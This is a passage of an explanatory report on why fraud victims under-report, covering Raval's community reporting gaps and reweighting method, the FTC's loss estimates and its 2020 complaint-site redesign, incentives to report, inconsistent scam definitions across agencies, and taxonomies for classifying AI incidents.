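Who reports also depends on the channel. In his study of millions of complaints from 2014 to 2018, Raval found that residents of heavily Black areas and of areas with many college graduates complained to the CFPB at especially high rates, compared with their rates for the FTC and the Better Business Bureaus. The CFPB's focus on finance explained part of the difference for Black areas but not the difference for graduates. Raval did not have customer lists for these complaints, so some of the variation may reflect who was harmed rather than who chose to report. Still, two agencies that each looked only at their own complaints could form very different pictures of who needs help.

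### Why do some communities complain less?

The gap in reporting between communities may come from a lack of information. Victims may not notice a $40 charge, or may not know where to report it. If this were the main cause, the gap should shrink when losses are large, because someone who has paid $2,000 for a business that never materialised has surely noticed and has good reason to find out where to complain.

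For Black areas, Raval found the opposite. The fall in the complaint-to-victim ratio was 52% in cases with small losses and 80% in cases with large ones. For Hispanic areas, the gap did shrink, from 76% to 47%. Raval concludes that information does not explain the pattern, since large gaps remained for both groups, but the Hispanic result is consistent with information playing some part.

He also doubts that distrust of government is the reason. In the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, 24% of white respondents agreed that most government administrators can be trusted to do what is best for the country, as did 26% of Black respondents and 31% of Hispanic respondents.

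People who avoid the government might still complain to a Better Business Bureau, so Raval compared the two channels in seven cases. A higher Black share of an area's population was associated with 82% fewer complaints to government and 51% fewer to the Bureaus, which is consistent with distrust of government. But for a higher Hispanic share, the drop was smaller for government (58%) than for the Bureaus (71%).

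These averages combine very different cases. Government bodies received 4% of such complaints in Case B and 85% in MoneyNow. Raval repeated the test on Ideal alone, where complaints split almost evenly between the two channels. The falls for the Black share were 70% and 63%, too close to tell apart. The test is still not decisive because, as he acknowledges, some people may think the Better Business Bureau is part of the government.

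Poverty does not explain the pattern either. The fall associated with an area's Black share was 61% where median household income was $30,000 and 66% where it was $100,000. For the Hispanic share, the falls were 49% and 38%.

Raval found that in areas where 10% of residents were born abroad, the complaint-to-victim ratio fell by 57% as the Hispanic share rose from 0 to 100%, but in areas where half were born abroad, it rose by 52%. Language barriers and fear of immigration enforcement would lead us to expect the opposite, with the fewest complaints coming from Hispanic areas with many immigrants. The estimates are imprecise, partly because areas with many Hispanic residents also tend to have many foreign-born ones, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

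Raval's remaining explanation is social trust, meaning people's general confidence in others and their sense of belonging to the wider society. In the General Social Survey, 39% of white respondents said that most people can be trusted, compared with 16% of Black and 17% of Hispanic respondents. People who feel excluded may see little point in filing a complaint that mainly helps strangers. This explanation is plausible, but Raval reaches it largely because he found little support for the others. He had no measure of how trusting the victims in his nine cases were.

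### How far complaint counts can mislead

Case B and MoneyNow are the extremes in Raval's table. Case B has 4,271 complaints and MoneyNow has 259, so Case B would look about 16 times as big to an official who had only the complaints to judge harm by.

Case B actually had about 6,800 times as many victims. The complaint counts understate its relative size by a factor of about 415.

The error is smaller if the official compares the cases by money lost. Case B's victims lost $40 to $90 each, or about $490 million to $1.1 billion in total. MoneyNow's 1,801 victims lost $2,800 each, or about $5 million in total. Case B's losses were therefore roughly 100 to 220 times as large, and the complaint counts understate that ratio by a factor of 6 to 13.

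Adding up the losses that people report, as agencies do for their headline totals, gives a worse result in this example. If the people who complained had lost the average amount, reported losses would come to between $171,000 and $384,000 for Case B and about $725,000 for MoneyNow. The official would rank MoneyNow first, even though people lost at least 97 times as much money in Case B.

Complaint counts can understate fraud because people seldom report small losses. A business that takes $60 from each of several million people can look minor in a complaint database, and incident counts for AI systems could understate harm in the same way.

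### Reweighting complaints

Raval proposes correcting for differences between communities by giving more weight to complaints from areas whose victims tend to stay silent. The calculation starts from an identity:

victim rate = complaint rate × (victim rate ÷ complaint rate)

An agency knows the complaint rate for each area but not the ratio in brackets. Raval predicts that ratio from the area's demographics, using the effects he estimated in the nine cases:

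predicted ratio = exp[Σ (β<sub>V</sub> − β<sub>C</sub>) × D]

D is the value of a characteristic, such as the Black share of the population, β<sub>V</sub> is its effect on the victim rate and β<sub>C</sub> is its effect on the complaint rate. The sum runs over all the characteristics. He then divides every area's ratio by the median zip code's ratio, so the median zip code has a weight of 1.

Half of all zip codes have weights between 0.86 and 1.19, so the correction is small for most places. But the median weight for majority-Black zip codes is 1.97. If a zip code with that weight sent ten complaints per 10,000 residents, the method would count them as nearly 20. In Los Angeles, complaints from Santa Monica and Malibu receive weights below 1, while those from South Central and East LA receive weights above 2.

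Nationally, entirely Black areas sent 30% to 40% more fraud complaints per person in 2015 than areas with no Black residents. After weighting, their implied victimisation rate was about 3.5 times as high. Entirely Hispanic areas sent about half as many complaints as areas with no Hispanic residents, but their implied victimisation rate was about 10% higher. Raval notes that earlier FTC surveys also found much higher victimisation rates among minorities, which gives the weighted figures some support.

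The method assumes that findings from nine cases apply to fraud in general. Those cases mostly involved companies that charged customers and kept records of them. A romance scammer keeps no customer database for the FTC to compare with complaints, and the victims may have different reasons for not reporting.

Weighting also cannot recover a problem that nobody has reported, because any weight multiplied by zero complaints is zero. It corrects only for where people live, not for the type of fraud. The weights for majority-Black areas are mostly between 1.45 and 2.54, while the complaint-to-victim ratio differs by a factor of about 415 between Case B and MoneyNow. An agency that weighted its complaints perfectly by area would still badly underestimate frauds that take small amounts from many people.

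### Estimating the total

The FTC uses the same nine cases to estimate how much money Americans lose to fraud. From Raval's data, it takes a reporting rate of 2.0% for cases with average losses under $1,000 and 6.7% for those with higher average losses. It then scales up the losses recorded in Consumer Sentinel to account for people who did not report.

The FTC's newest estimate of fraud losses for all ages is as high as $195.9 billion for 2024, according to PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says*. The upper estimate for 2023 was $158.3 billion. Reported losses in 2024 were about $12.8 billion by the FTC's later count, and dividing that by 6.7% gives $191 billion. Nearly all of the upper estimate seems to come from applying the 6.7% rate to everything except small losses.

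That rate is poorly supported. It matches the simple average of the rates in three cases, AdvStrategy, Guidance and MoneyNow, although MoneyNow had far fewer victims than the other two and a much higher complaint rate. Pooling the victims of all three gives 3.9%, which would raise the FTC's upper estimate above $320 billion, so the true total could be higher than the FTC's upper figure.

The 2.0% rate is even less reliable. It matches the average of the other six cases, but PHLG accounts for most of that average, with 109 complaints per 1,000 victims. Without PHLG, the average falls to about 0.26%. Raval excluded PHLG when he compared small and large losses, partly because 90% of its complaints went to Western Union or MoneyGram. An error in this rate would affect the money total less than an estimate of the number of victims, because small losses contribute little to the total.

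None of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more, yet very large losses make up most of the money. *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans Over 60* (Novak, 2026) quotes the FTC's finding that losses over $100,000 were 6% of older adults' loss reports in 2025 but 70% of the money they reported losing. If the 6.7% reporting rate also applies to losses this large, one unverified report of a $500,000 loss adds about $7.5 million to the national estimate, but if people nearly always report such losses, it should add little more than $500,000.

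This is why the FTC gives such a wide range. People aged 60 and over reported losing just over $3 billion to fraud in 2025, but the FTC's latest estimate is that they lost between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress*). The range for 2024 was $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion. The upper figure rose by 47% while reported losses rose by only about a quarter, so some of the increase probably comes from how the estimate is calculated rather than from more fraud.

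Other estimates also vary widely. The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) puts the cost of online scams and crimes at a minimum of $119 billion a year and calls this conservative. Its similarity to the FTC's upper figure for older adults is a coincidence, since it covers all ages and a different year. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) mentions estimates of more than $500 billion.

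GAO found that the US government has no official estimate of the total number of scams or the money lost to them, and recommended producing one. The FBI disagreed with the recommendation, and the FTC took no position.

The missing figure would be hard to get from a survey like the FTC's, even one that covered investment fraud. In 2024, 5,125 older adults reported losing more than $100,000. If they were 6.7% of all older adults who lost that much, the true number was about 76,000, or roughly one in a thousand Americans of that age. Interviews with 3,717 adults of all ages would probably reach only one or two of them, so the estimate of the largest losses would depend on whether those one or two people responded.

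## What makes more people report?

Economists would call a fraud report a public good because it benefits people whether or not they helped to provide it. Suppose a man loses $60 to a fake online shop and spends 20 minutes reporting it. If his report helps the FTC shut the shop down, thousands of other shoppers benefit, but he probably won't get his $60 back. He would also have benefited from other victims' reports without filing one himself. Too few people report fraud because everyone can leave the reporting to somebody else.

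Sjoberg, Mellon and Peixoto, in *The Effect of Bureaucratic Responsiveness on Citizen Participation*, write the decision as a simple formula:

R = P × B − C

The reward from reporting is R = P × B − C, where P is the probability that the report has an effect, B is the benefit to the reporter if it does, and C is the time and effort it takes. People report when R is positive. If a man who lost $60 thinks he has a 1% chance of recovering it, that chance is worth 60 cents to him, which is too little to justify spending 20 minutes on a report. But B can also include the satisfaction of protecting other people. This must matter to many reporters, since most fraud reports to the FTC mention no loss.

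An agency that wants more reports can make reporting easier, give people more reason to care about the result, or act on reports more often.

### The FTC's new website

On 22 October 2020, the FTC replaced its online complaint site, Complaint Assistant, with ReportFraud.ftc.gov. *Amplifying Consumers' Voice* (Grosz and Raval, 2024), by two FTC economists, measures the effect of the change. The version published in *Marketing Science* (Grosz and Raval, 2025) reports the same main results.

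The old site had done badly in user tests. Users read on one of the first screens that the FTC could not resolve individual complaints, so many thought filing one was a waste of time. They found the long list of categories stressful and worried about choosing the wrong one. They then had to go through seven steps and could not describe what had happened to them until the sixth.

On the FTC's new site, people choose one of ten broad categories and then a narrower one, or click "something else". Only two steps follow, and people describe what happened in the first. The FTC also cut text and made the type larger. The homepage has the slogan "Report to help fight fraud!" above a drawing of houses and people, and it urges visitors to protect their community. The FTC still tells people that it cannot resolve individual reports, but further down the page, next to an explanation of how investigators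 use reports.

### More complaints overnight

Grosz and Raval used a regression discontinuity design, which tests for a sudden jump when something changes. They fitted one straight line to the daily complaint counts for the 60 days before the switch and another to those for the 60 days after, adjusting for the day of the week. The gap between the two lines on 22 October is the estimated effect. Steady growth in fraud over the autumn would make the lines slope upwards but would not create a gap.

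The FTC had not announced the new site in advance, so people who came to report on 21 and 22 October should have been similar. The estimate would still be wrong if fraud surged on the day of the switch, but this is unlikely because complaints to the FTC's phone line, the CFPB and the Better Business Bureau did not change significantly.

Completed online complaints to the FTC rose by about 33%. Grosz and Raval give the figure as 28% because they calculate most of their percentage changes in logarithms, which understates large increases. The number of visitors did not change significantly, but the share who completed a complaint rose by 7 percentage points, so the extra complaints came from people who would have abandoned the old form. These figures imply that fewer than a third of visitors filed a complaint even on the new site, though some had presumably come only to read.

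Not all of these complaints were new to the FTC. Complaints about criminals claiming unemployment benefits in someone else's name rose sharply, even though the FTC has a separate site for identity theft. Grosz and Raval think some victims switched to ReportFraud because it had become easier to use.

People also filled in more of the optional fields. The share who gave their age rose by 13 percentage points, and the share who gave their zip code rose by 9. The share who named the company or person they were complaining about, which matters more to an investigator, rose by nearly 6 points. On the old site, these questions came before the narrative, and Grosz and Raval suspect that people skipped them to get to their story.

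The narratives became easier to read and 36% shorter. The new reporters may have been less practised writers or have had less to complain about. People may also have left out details they had already entered in other fields. Shorter narratives could make new types of fraud harder to spot, but the people who used to give up would otherwise have sent the agency nothing.

### Who and what the redesign added

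Grosz and Raval could not identify which individuals reported because of the redesign, but they could work out what those people were like on average:

average for added reporters = average for existing reporters + change in overall average × (1 + g) ÷ g

For every 100 complaints the old site would have received, the new one received 128, and the average reading level of the narratives fell by 0.9 of a US school grade. If the first 100 narratives were unchanged, the other 28 must have averaged about four grades lower to account for the fall.

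| | Existing reporters | Reporters added by the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Imposter scams | 18% | 42% |
| Telemarketing | 7% | 22% |
| Online shopping and reviews | 10% | 13% |
| Unwanted texts or emails | 25% | 7% |
| Reported losing money | 23% | 20% |
| Reading level of narrative (US school grade) | 9.2 | 5.0 |

The calculation assumes that the redesign did not change what existing reporters submitted. This is reasonable for the type of scam but doubtful for the writing, because the redesign moved the narrative box for everyone. Some of the fall in reading level may therefore come from people who would have reported anyway.

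The figures for scam types are also estimates. The FTC changed its categories on the same day as it made the other changes, so Grosz and Raval trained a language model to predict the new categories from the narratives, then applied it to complaints from before and after that day. On complaints held back for testing, the model predicted the correct category, out of five, 61% of the time.

Measured this way, telemarketing complaints rose by 66% and imposter scam complaints by 53%. These scammers call many people but take money from only a few, so most people who report a call have no money to recover and are probably trying to warn others. The share of all complaints that mentioned a loss hardly changed, however, so the redesign did not overwhelm the FTC with trivial reports.

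Words such as "vehicle" and "repair" also became more common in the narratives. The old site had put cars under "Other", while the new one listed car sales and repairs as a main category. Grosz and Raval suggest that the new category showed people they had come to the right place. A complaint form that never mentions AI could discourage people from complaining about a chatbot.

### Gaps between communities

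An easier form did not close the racial gaps in reporting. Grosz and Raval estimated race from people's names and found that complaints rose by 34% among Asian consumers, 31% among white consumers, 27% among Black consumers and 24% among Latino consumers. When they also used zip codes to estimate race, the rise was 20% for Black consumers and 22% for Latino consumers.

They see this as support for Raval's earlier argument that these gaps come from a feeling of exclusion rather than the difficulty of complaining. But the redesign could only affect people who reached the FTC's site, so the gaps could still be partly due to victims not knowing about it.

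However, after the switch, more complaints came from zip codes where victims are unlikely to complain, according to the weights Raval had calculated from the nine fraud cases. The average weight rose by 9%. Some of this increase may be an illusion, because more people were now giving their zip codes. If people in those areas had already been complaining but leaving the field blank, they would look like new reporters.

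### An easier form or a better message?

Grosz and Raval cannot tell which change produced the extra complaints, because the FTC made all the changes at once. The message about protecting the community might explain the growth in reports from people with nothing to recover, but so could the shorter form, since people with little to gain are the most likely to give up on a long one. To separate the two effects, the FTC would have had to randomly assign visitors to different versions of the site.

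This makes the result hard to copy. An agency that borrowed the slogan but kept its seven-step form might see no improvement. Grosz and Raval also doubt that the message would suit every agency. People who complain to the CFPB have a better chance of getting something back, and a message about helping the community might distract them from that goal.

The method also measures only the immediate jump. It cannot show whether the FTC's later publicity raised reporting gradually or whether the extra complaints helped investigators catch anyone.

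### What do reporters get back?

People who report fraud may get little back. GAO auditors sent seven undercover complaints to each of the FTC, the CFPB and IC3, reporting payments of between $350 and $1,000, and none led to a refund.

The FTC replied to all seven by email, suggesting next steps. In four of the five gift-card cases, it told the auditor to contact the card's issuer quickly, but in the fifth it recommended only general precautions, such as hanging up on robocalls and changing passwords. IC3 displayed a message on its website when the auditors submitted their complaints but never emailed or phoned them. The CFPB replied each time, though usually without an answer from a company.

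The auditors also complained directly to the gift-card issuers. One issuer posted a cheque for the card's balance after seeing proof of purchase, which was the only refund the auditors received. Another thanked the auditor and sent four tips on avoiding scams. A third directed two complaints to a public forum for other customers to answer, but no one answered them. The fourth froze the card but referred the auditor to the FTC for a refund, while the FTC referred the auditor to the issuer.

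These cases are only illustrative. Real victims might do worse with the issuers, because GAO's cards still had money on them, and a scammer would usually have spent it by the time a victim contacted the issuer.

In a survey by AARP, an American organisation for older people, and the FINRA Investor Education Foundation, 47% of respondents thought that reporting a scam was a lost cause. In terms of the formula, they thought P was close to zero. GAO's findings give little reason to disagree with them if all they wanted was their money back.

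### When a report can recover money

Bank transfers are the main exception, because the FBI can recover most of the money if victims report within a day.

When a complaint qualifies, IC3's recovery team sends the transaction details to a contact at the receiving bank and asks the bank to freeze the account. If the money has moved, the team can ask the next bank to do the same. In 2025 the team requested freezes in 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion, and banks froze $679 million, or 58%, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026). Freezing the money is only the first step in returning it. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* gives a rate of 61% for transfers within the United States, which implies about 52% for transfers abroad.

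A report to IC3 can get results that victims cannot get alone. In August 2025, homebuyers sent more than $449,000 to a criminal posing as their lawyers. They told their bank, and their real lawyers tried to contact the receiving bank without success. After they complained to IC3, the recovery team reached the receiving bank, which confirmed that it was holding the full amount.

Few reporters can expect this. The 3,900 cases were about 0.4% of the complaints IC3 received in 2025, and they averaged nearly $300,000 at stake. The figures cannot show whether the hope of getting money back persuades more people to report, though it gives victims of large frauds a selfish reason to do so.

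Even a report filed for selfish reasons can help others. In March 2025 an elderly home buyer in Missouri reported sending $1.3 million to a fraudulent account, and IC3's team had it frozen. The next month a city government office in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank questioned the payment, and the city's bank was able to recall it.

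IC3 complaints also help the FBI find people who do not yet know they are victims. In 2025, FBI agents used the complaints to warn 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, 78% of whom had not realised they were being scammed. The FBI estimates that the warnings saved them $226 million.

### Does a response bring more reports?

The best evidence on this comes from city residents who report potholes, broken pavements and faulty streetlights.

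Sjoberg and colleagues studied 399,364 reports on FixMyStreet, a British website that forwards reports of street problems to the local council. When the council fixed the first problem a person reported, that person was 57% more likely to submit a second report. The repair may not explain the whole increase, because well-run councils probably fix more problems and their residents may be more willing to contact them anyway.

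In *Broken Cities*, Trucco (2017) ran an experiment with the city government of Buenos Aires. The city made extra repairs to broken pavements that residents had reported, at places and times Trucco chose at random. Each repair led to about 20% more complaints about other problems on the same and adjacent blocks, mostly within a month.

Most of the new complaints came from people who had not complained before. People who had already reported the pavement complained again only if something was wrong with the repair. A response can therefore lead new people to report, as long as they can see it.

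Trucco also found evidence that people were responding to the city's attention rather than just noticing more problems. Faster repairs prompted more complaints, but pavement repairs by utility companies, which were unrelated to residents' requests, did not.

Boston sent some users of its reporting app photographs of the work it had done on their requests. Buell, Porter and Norton (2021), in *Surfacing the Submerged State*, found that these users submitted 60% more requests over the next 13 months than users who received no photographs. The difference was greatest among users whose earlier requests the city had handled at least moderately well.

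In a second study, Buell and colleagues showed Boston residents a website with the public's requests and the city's efforts to deal with them. This made residents 14% more trusting of the government. But when the website also showed the growing backlog of unanswered requests, residents were no more trusting than people who had seen none of it.

These findings may not fully apply to fraud, because neighbours can see a mended pavement, while a fraud investigation is usually confidential and may take years. An agency could still tell people when their reports had contributed to a public warning or a court case, which the FTC's standard email does not do. The Boston results suggest that such messages would work best at an agency that acts on a reasonable share of its reports. If an agency acts on very few, disclosing this might not encourage anyone to report.

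### Community groups and anonymity

In March 2021 the FTC launched its Community Advocate Center to get more reports from lower-income areas. Legal aid organisations can use it to report fraud for their clients, who then don't have to find the site or fill in the form themselves. The FTC gives each organisation its own link, flags the reports for its investigators, and sends the organisation combined data on its reports.

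Grosz and Raval applied their method to the day of the announcement and found no significant rise in online complaints overall, though complaints from mobile devices rose by 7%. This tested the publicity rather than the service, because legal aid groups would have needed time to sign up and meet clients with something to report. The method would also miss a gradual increase. The service remains a promising idea without much evidence behind it.

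Victims without an adviser may have trouble finding out where to report. GAO found scam notices on fewer than half of the 147 gift-card displays it inspected in 68 shops. Some notices named an agency to contact, while others gave only the company's website. In one shop, a notice told customers to ask for a brochure about fraud. Staff took about half an hour to find the brochures, which were locked in the safe and should have been destroyed more than two years earlier.

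None of these studies tested whether people report more when they can stay anonymous. Almost everyone who completes the FTC's online form gives a name, so most of them evidently don't mind being identified. But people who do mind may never start the form, and the FTC's records can't show how many there are.

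## Why is it hard to sort reports into categories?

An agency has to decide what its reports are about before it can count them. The FTC, the FBI and the CFPB do not share a definition of a scam, and GAO found that none of their annual complaint reports defined the term.

Suppose one criminal steals a man's banking password and takes $500, and another poses as his landlord and persuades him to send $500. The FBI generally calls the theft fraud and the trick a scam, though it sometimes uses the words interchangeably. The FTC treats the words as synonyms and doesn't track the difference, because it considers the harm to be the same. The difference can matter a great deal to the man, though, because US law may require his bank to refund a payment he never authorised, but generally not one he made himself.

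The agencies also sort imposter scams differently. The FTC's category includes criminals who pose as businesses, government officials or romantic partners, while the FBI lists government impersonation and romance scams as separate types of crime. A report of a romance scam therefore adds to the FTC's total for imposter scams but not to the FBI's total for government impersonation. The CFPB does not define types of imposter scam. Its form offers an impersonation option for complaints about debt collectors pursuing a phone bill, but not for complaints about those pursuing credit card debt.

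### Three counts of scams in 2023

GAO obtained an estimate from each agency of the scam complaints it received in 2023.

| Agency | Complaints | Reported losses | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | More than 280,000 | More than $7.8 billion | Reports in three Consumer Sentinel categories: imposter scams, sweepstakes and lotteries, and investment fraud |
| FBI | 589,355 | $10.55 billion | Complaints to IC3 about scams in which the victim stated a loss |
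| CFPB | 3,210 | No estimate | Complaints that a text-analysis model flagged as possible scams on payment apps |

Adding these figures together would count some victims twice, as with the agencies' overall totals. It would also leave people out. The FTC chose its three categories because they often involve tricking a victim into making a bank transfer, so its figure omits most people who paid a fake online shop.

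In reports that banks filed in 2021, the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network found $200 billion in suspicious activity involving impersonation. This is more than 25 times the losses the FTC estimated for 2023, but it measures activity that looked suspicious to a bank rather than money that victims lost, and it includes duplicate filings.

### Who should choose the category?

Some people chose the wrong crime type on IC3's old form, which was an easy mistake to make. Suppose a man pays a caller who claims to be a computer technician, and the caller then persuades him to move his savings into cryptocurrency to keep them safe. The man knows what happened to him, but he may not know whether to call it a tech support scam, an investment scam or impersonation.

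FBI officials told GAO that they could add a question about scam type to the current form, but that an analyst would still have to check the answers. The question would therefore save little work.

The FTC still asks people to choose a category from a menu, which it simplified in 2020. The number of reports grows every year, and the FTC has started using machine learning to check each report's category against its narrative. Such software makes mistakes too. Grosz and Raval's model put some FTC complaints in the wrong category.

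CFPB officials also rely on the narrative to tell whether a complaint concerns a scam, because the form offers "fraud or scam" as an option for only some products. The three agencies use very different forms, but all depend on what people write in their own words.

### Why the agencies have not agreed

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has tried to supply a common standard. In September 2023 a work group of payments and fraud experts that it had set up defined a scam as "the use of deception or manipulation intended to achieve financial gain". In June 2024 the group added the ScamClassifier model, a series of questions that leads the user to a category and then a type of scam. The model covers attempted and successful scams, and includes both payments that victims authorised and payments that criminals made after getting into an account.

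The FBI, the FTC and the CFPB were not in the work group. The FBI objects that the definition is too broad and describes fraud in general. The FTC objects that it leaves out some of what the agency needs, because the law makes the FTC responsible for policing a wide range of conduct. A compromise would be difficult, since narrowing the definition for the FBI would make it less useful to the FTC.

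Agencies do not always use the standards they help design. The FBI and the FTC helped develop a fraud taxonomy that the Stanford Center on Longevity published in 2015. The FTC does not use the taxonomy in its complaint reports because the categories do not cover the full range of today's scams and the types of imposter scam are out of date.

GAO made 16 recommendations in April 2025, including a common definition and more consistent data collection. In July 2026 GAO still listed all 16 as open. The agencies are partly waiting for one another:

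- The CFPB says it needs agreed definitions before it can act, and is watching what the FBI and the FTC do.
- The FBI is waiting for Congress, where proposed legislation would create a central repository for victims' complaints.
- The FTC said in November 2025 that it would review how it fits contributors' data into its own categories. GAO has had no further news from it.

GAO replies that the agencies could agree on a definition without a new law. The FBI's annual report now includes information on "cyber-enabled fraud," but GAO does not accept this as an estimate of scams.

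The agencies mainly argue that they work under different laws and have different jobs. The FBI told GAO that it cannot make other agencies adopt a definition. It also thinks that using investigators' time to estimate the total number of scams would waste public money. The FTC also worries about diverting staff from law enforcement.

These objections are reasonable from an investigator's point of view. FBI officials say that using "fraud" and "scam" interchangeably has no significant effect on their investigations, and a detective with 200 complaints about the same call centre can pursue it under either name. Inconsistent categories are mainly a problem for people who want to know how common scams are or whether a policy has reduced them. Neither the FBI nor the FTC sees answering those questions as its first responsibility.

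### Classifying AI incidents by harm or by cause

Taxonomies for AI incidents mostly classify either the harm or its cause. CSET's AI Harm Taxonomy separates tangible harm, which requires an observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm, which often depends on social norms. It also distinguishes harm that has happened from harm that may happen later, and its categories include financial loss, damage to physical health and human rights violations.

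The MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks, has a domain taxonomy and a causal taxonomy. The domain taxonomy has seven broad areas, including discrimination, misinformation and malicious use, which Sidhu and colleagues say divide into 24 subdomains. The causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system was responsible, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment.

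The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF), described in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022), covers technical causes in more detail. It classifies incidents by what the AI system was meant to do, how its developers built it, and the technical reasons it caused harm.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how these taxonomies differ. Authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The families suffered severe financial hardship, many children went into foster care, and the government resigned. The table gives one reasonable classification under each taxonomy.

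| Taxonomy | What it asks | Possible classification |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | What harm occurred? | Tangible: financial loss. Intangible: violation of human rights |
| MIT domain | What kind of risk was it? | Discrimination |
| MIT causal | Who or what caused it, was it intentional, and when did it arise? | AI system; unintentional; after deployment |
| GMF | What was the system for, how did it work, and why did it fail? | Goal: detecting fraud (known). Method: machine learning (potential). Failure: biased data (potential) |

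Readers could disagree about how to classify even this well-documented case. Officials acted on the algorithm's results, so another reader could put "human" as the cause. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) also points out that nobody knows exactly when the algorithm became part of the decisions, or when the harm to the families ended. An editor could record the scandal as one incident or as a separate incident for each family.

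GMF deals with missing facts by using the labels "known" and "potential", shown in the last row. People who classify incidents under GMF give each entry one of these labels, save the passages they relied on, and explain their reasoning. Later editors can then change an entry from "potential" to "known" if better evidence appears.

Some incidents do not fit GMF at all. When a criminal uses an AI speech tool to imitate a woman's grandson and ask her for bail money, the tool works as intended, so there is no technical failure to record. CSET's taxonomy still covers her financial loss, and MIT's domain taxonomy has a subdomain for fraud, scams and targeted manipulation.

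Classifying by harm is probably more practical for a public reporting channel than classifying by cause. A Dutch parent could have described the demand for money and its effect on the family, but not the data behind the algorithm. If a public form asked what caused the failure, most people would have to guess or leave the question blank. Companies know more, though Paeth and colleagues warn that even their logs may be incomplete or lost.

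### Do people agree on the categories?

CSET's researchers repeatedly revised their definitions, examples and procedures so that different people would classify reports more consistently. This reduced disagreements but did not eliminate them. Paeth and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreements partly to people's different cultural and personal experiences. Intangible harm is especially difficult to classify because it may be impossible to tell whether it happened or only could have happened.

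Researchers often measure agreement with a statistic called Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (P<sub>o</sub> − P<sub>e</sub>) ÷ (1 − P<sub>e</sub>)

P<sub>o</sub> is the share of cases on which two people agree, and P<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two people each put 90% of reports in one category and 10% in another. They would agree on 82% of reports by chance, so if they agreed on 90%, kappa would be only 0.44.

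The highest agreement score comes from a small test of a narrow taxonomy. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) sorts failures in the measurement of AI systems into six classes. An engineer at Meta who specialises in evaluating language models classified 20 incidents without seeing the author's answers and matched all 20, which gives a kappa of 1. But 20 cases are too few to establish that agreement is always perfect. Two people who agree on 86% of cases on average would have about a one in 20 chance of agreeing on all 20.

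Some of those incidents were hard to classify even for experts. A chatbot's invented legal advice, for example, fit one class for its cause (a model error) and another for its consequence (legal liability). Both people chose the consequence. Members of the public might choose differently unless the form included instructions on which to put first.

Agreement was lower in *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), which classifies how people and organisations respond to AI incidents rather than the harm itself. Two people labelled the same responses, and the overlap between their labels was 0.66, where 1 means identical labels. The overlap between a language model's labels and each person's was higher, at 0.76 and 0.81. Agreement can also be good overall but poor for particular categories. For "conflict of interest protections", the kappa between the two people was only 0.17.

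Language models could do much of the sorting if they are as consistent as people. By 2024, CSET's taxonomy had been applied to 214 of the more than 750 incidents in the AI Incident Database, and the GMF taxonomy to 188. A language model has since classified the whole database under MIT's two taxonomies and a severity scale based on CSET's. *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, the database's own account of this work, calls it a proof of concept.

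The MIT AI Risk Repository says its model agrees with a consensus of experts about as often as two experts agree with each other. The evidence for this is still limited. The repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot test on ten incidents, one from each of the seven domains and three more from the most common ones. If each incident belongs to a single subdomain, at least 14 of the 24 subdomains had no test case. The researchers present the pilot as preparation for a larger study.

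Reviewers can agree on a report's category and still be wrong. The AI Incident Database relies mainly on news articles and other public sources. If every article about an incident gives the wrong cause, two careful readers and a language model may all choose the same wrong category.

### One standard taxonomy or several?

Incompatible records are hard to combine, which is the case for a single standard. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* compared the AI Incident Database with the AIAAIC Repository and found only six fields in common: the incident's number, title, description and date, and the system's developer and deployer. AIAAIC also records the country and sector, while the AI Incident Database records who was harmed. A researcher who combined the two could not easily find out which groups AI systems had harmed in each country. The paper recommends standard taxonomies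 and data fields, and regular audits to catch misclassified incidents.

Sidhu and colleagues see more value in having several taxonomies. They argue that conflicting definitions of an AI incident cause trouble because a legal definition determines what companies must report, but that different taxonomies can coexist because they serve different purposes. A regulator may want to know how many people lost money, while an engineer may want to know which kind of model failed. The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies on the principle that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently.

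These arguments are compatible if the standard applies to basic facts rather than interpretations. The two databases are hard to combine mainly because each leaves out facts that the other records. If both recorded the country and the people harmed, researchers could sort the combined records however they chose. GAO similarly advises the fraud agencies to collect the loss and payment method consistently, but it also wants them to agree on types of scam, which is harder.

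Another approach is to run a new search of the records for each question instead of relying on fixed categories. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* proposes that each question specify who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count, and over what period. A language model then looks for incidents that match and also returns partial matches, such as an adult's case when the question was about teenagers. Many partial matches may mean the question is too narrow.

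The researchers tried this on conversations in which American users sought support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage them. The model found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but it estimated that those 12 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Some described one person's case, while three were composite accounts, including one based on OpenAI's statement about its users. Counting entries would therefore be very misleading, even if every entry were categorized correctly.

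### What happens when the categories change

Any taxonomy of a changing technology will need revision. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a taxonomy based on AI methods that predates the transformer, the design behind modern language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Adding a category solves that problem but can create a false increase in the data. If a database introduced a category for voice cloning in 2027, the count would jump from zero even if criminals had been cloning voices at the same rate for years.

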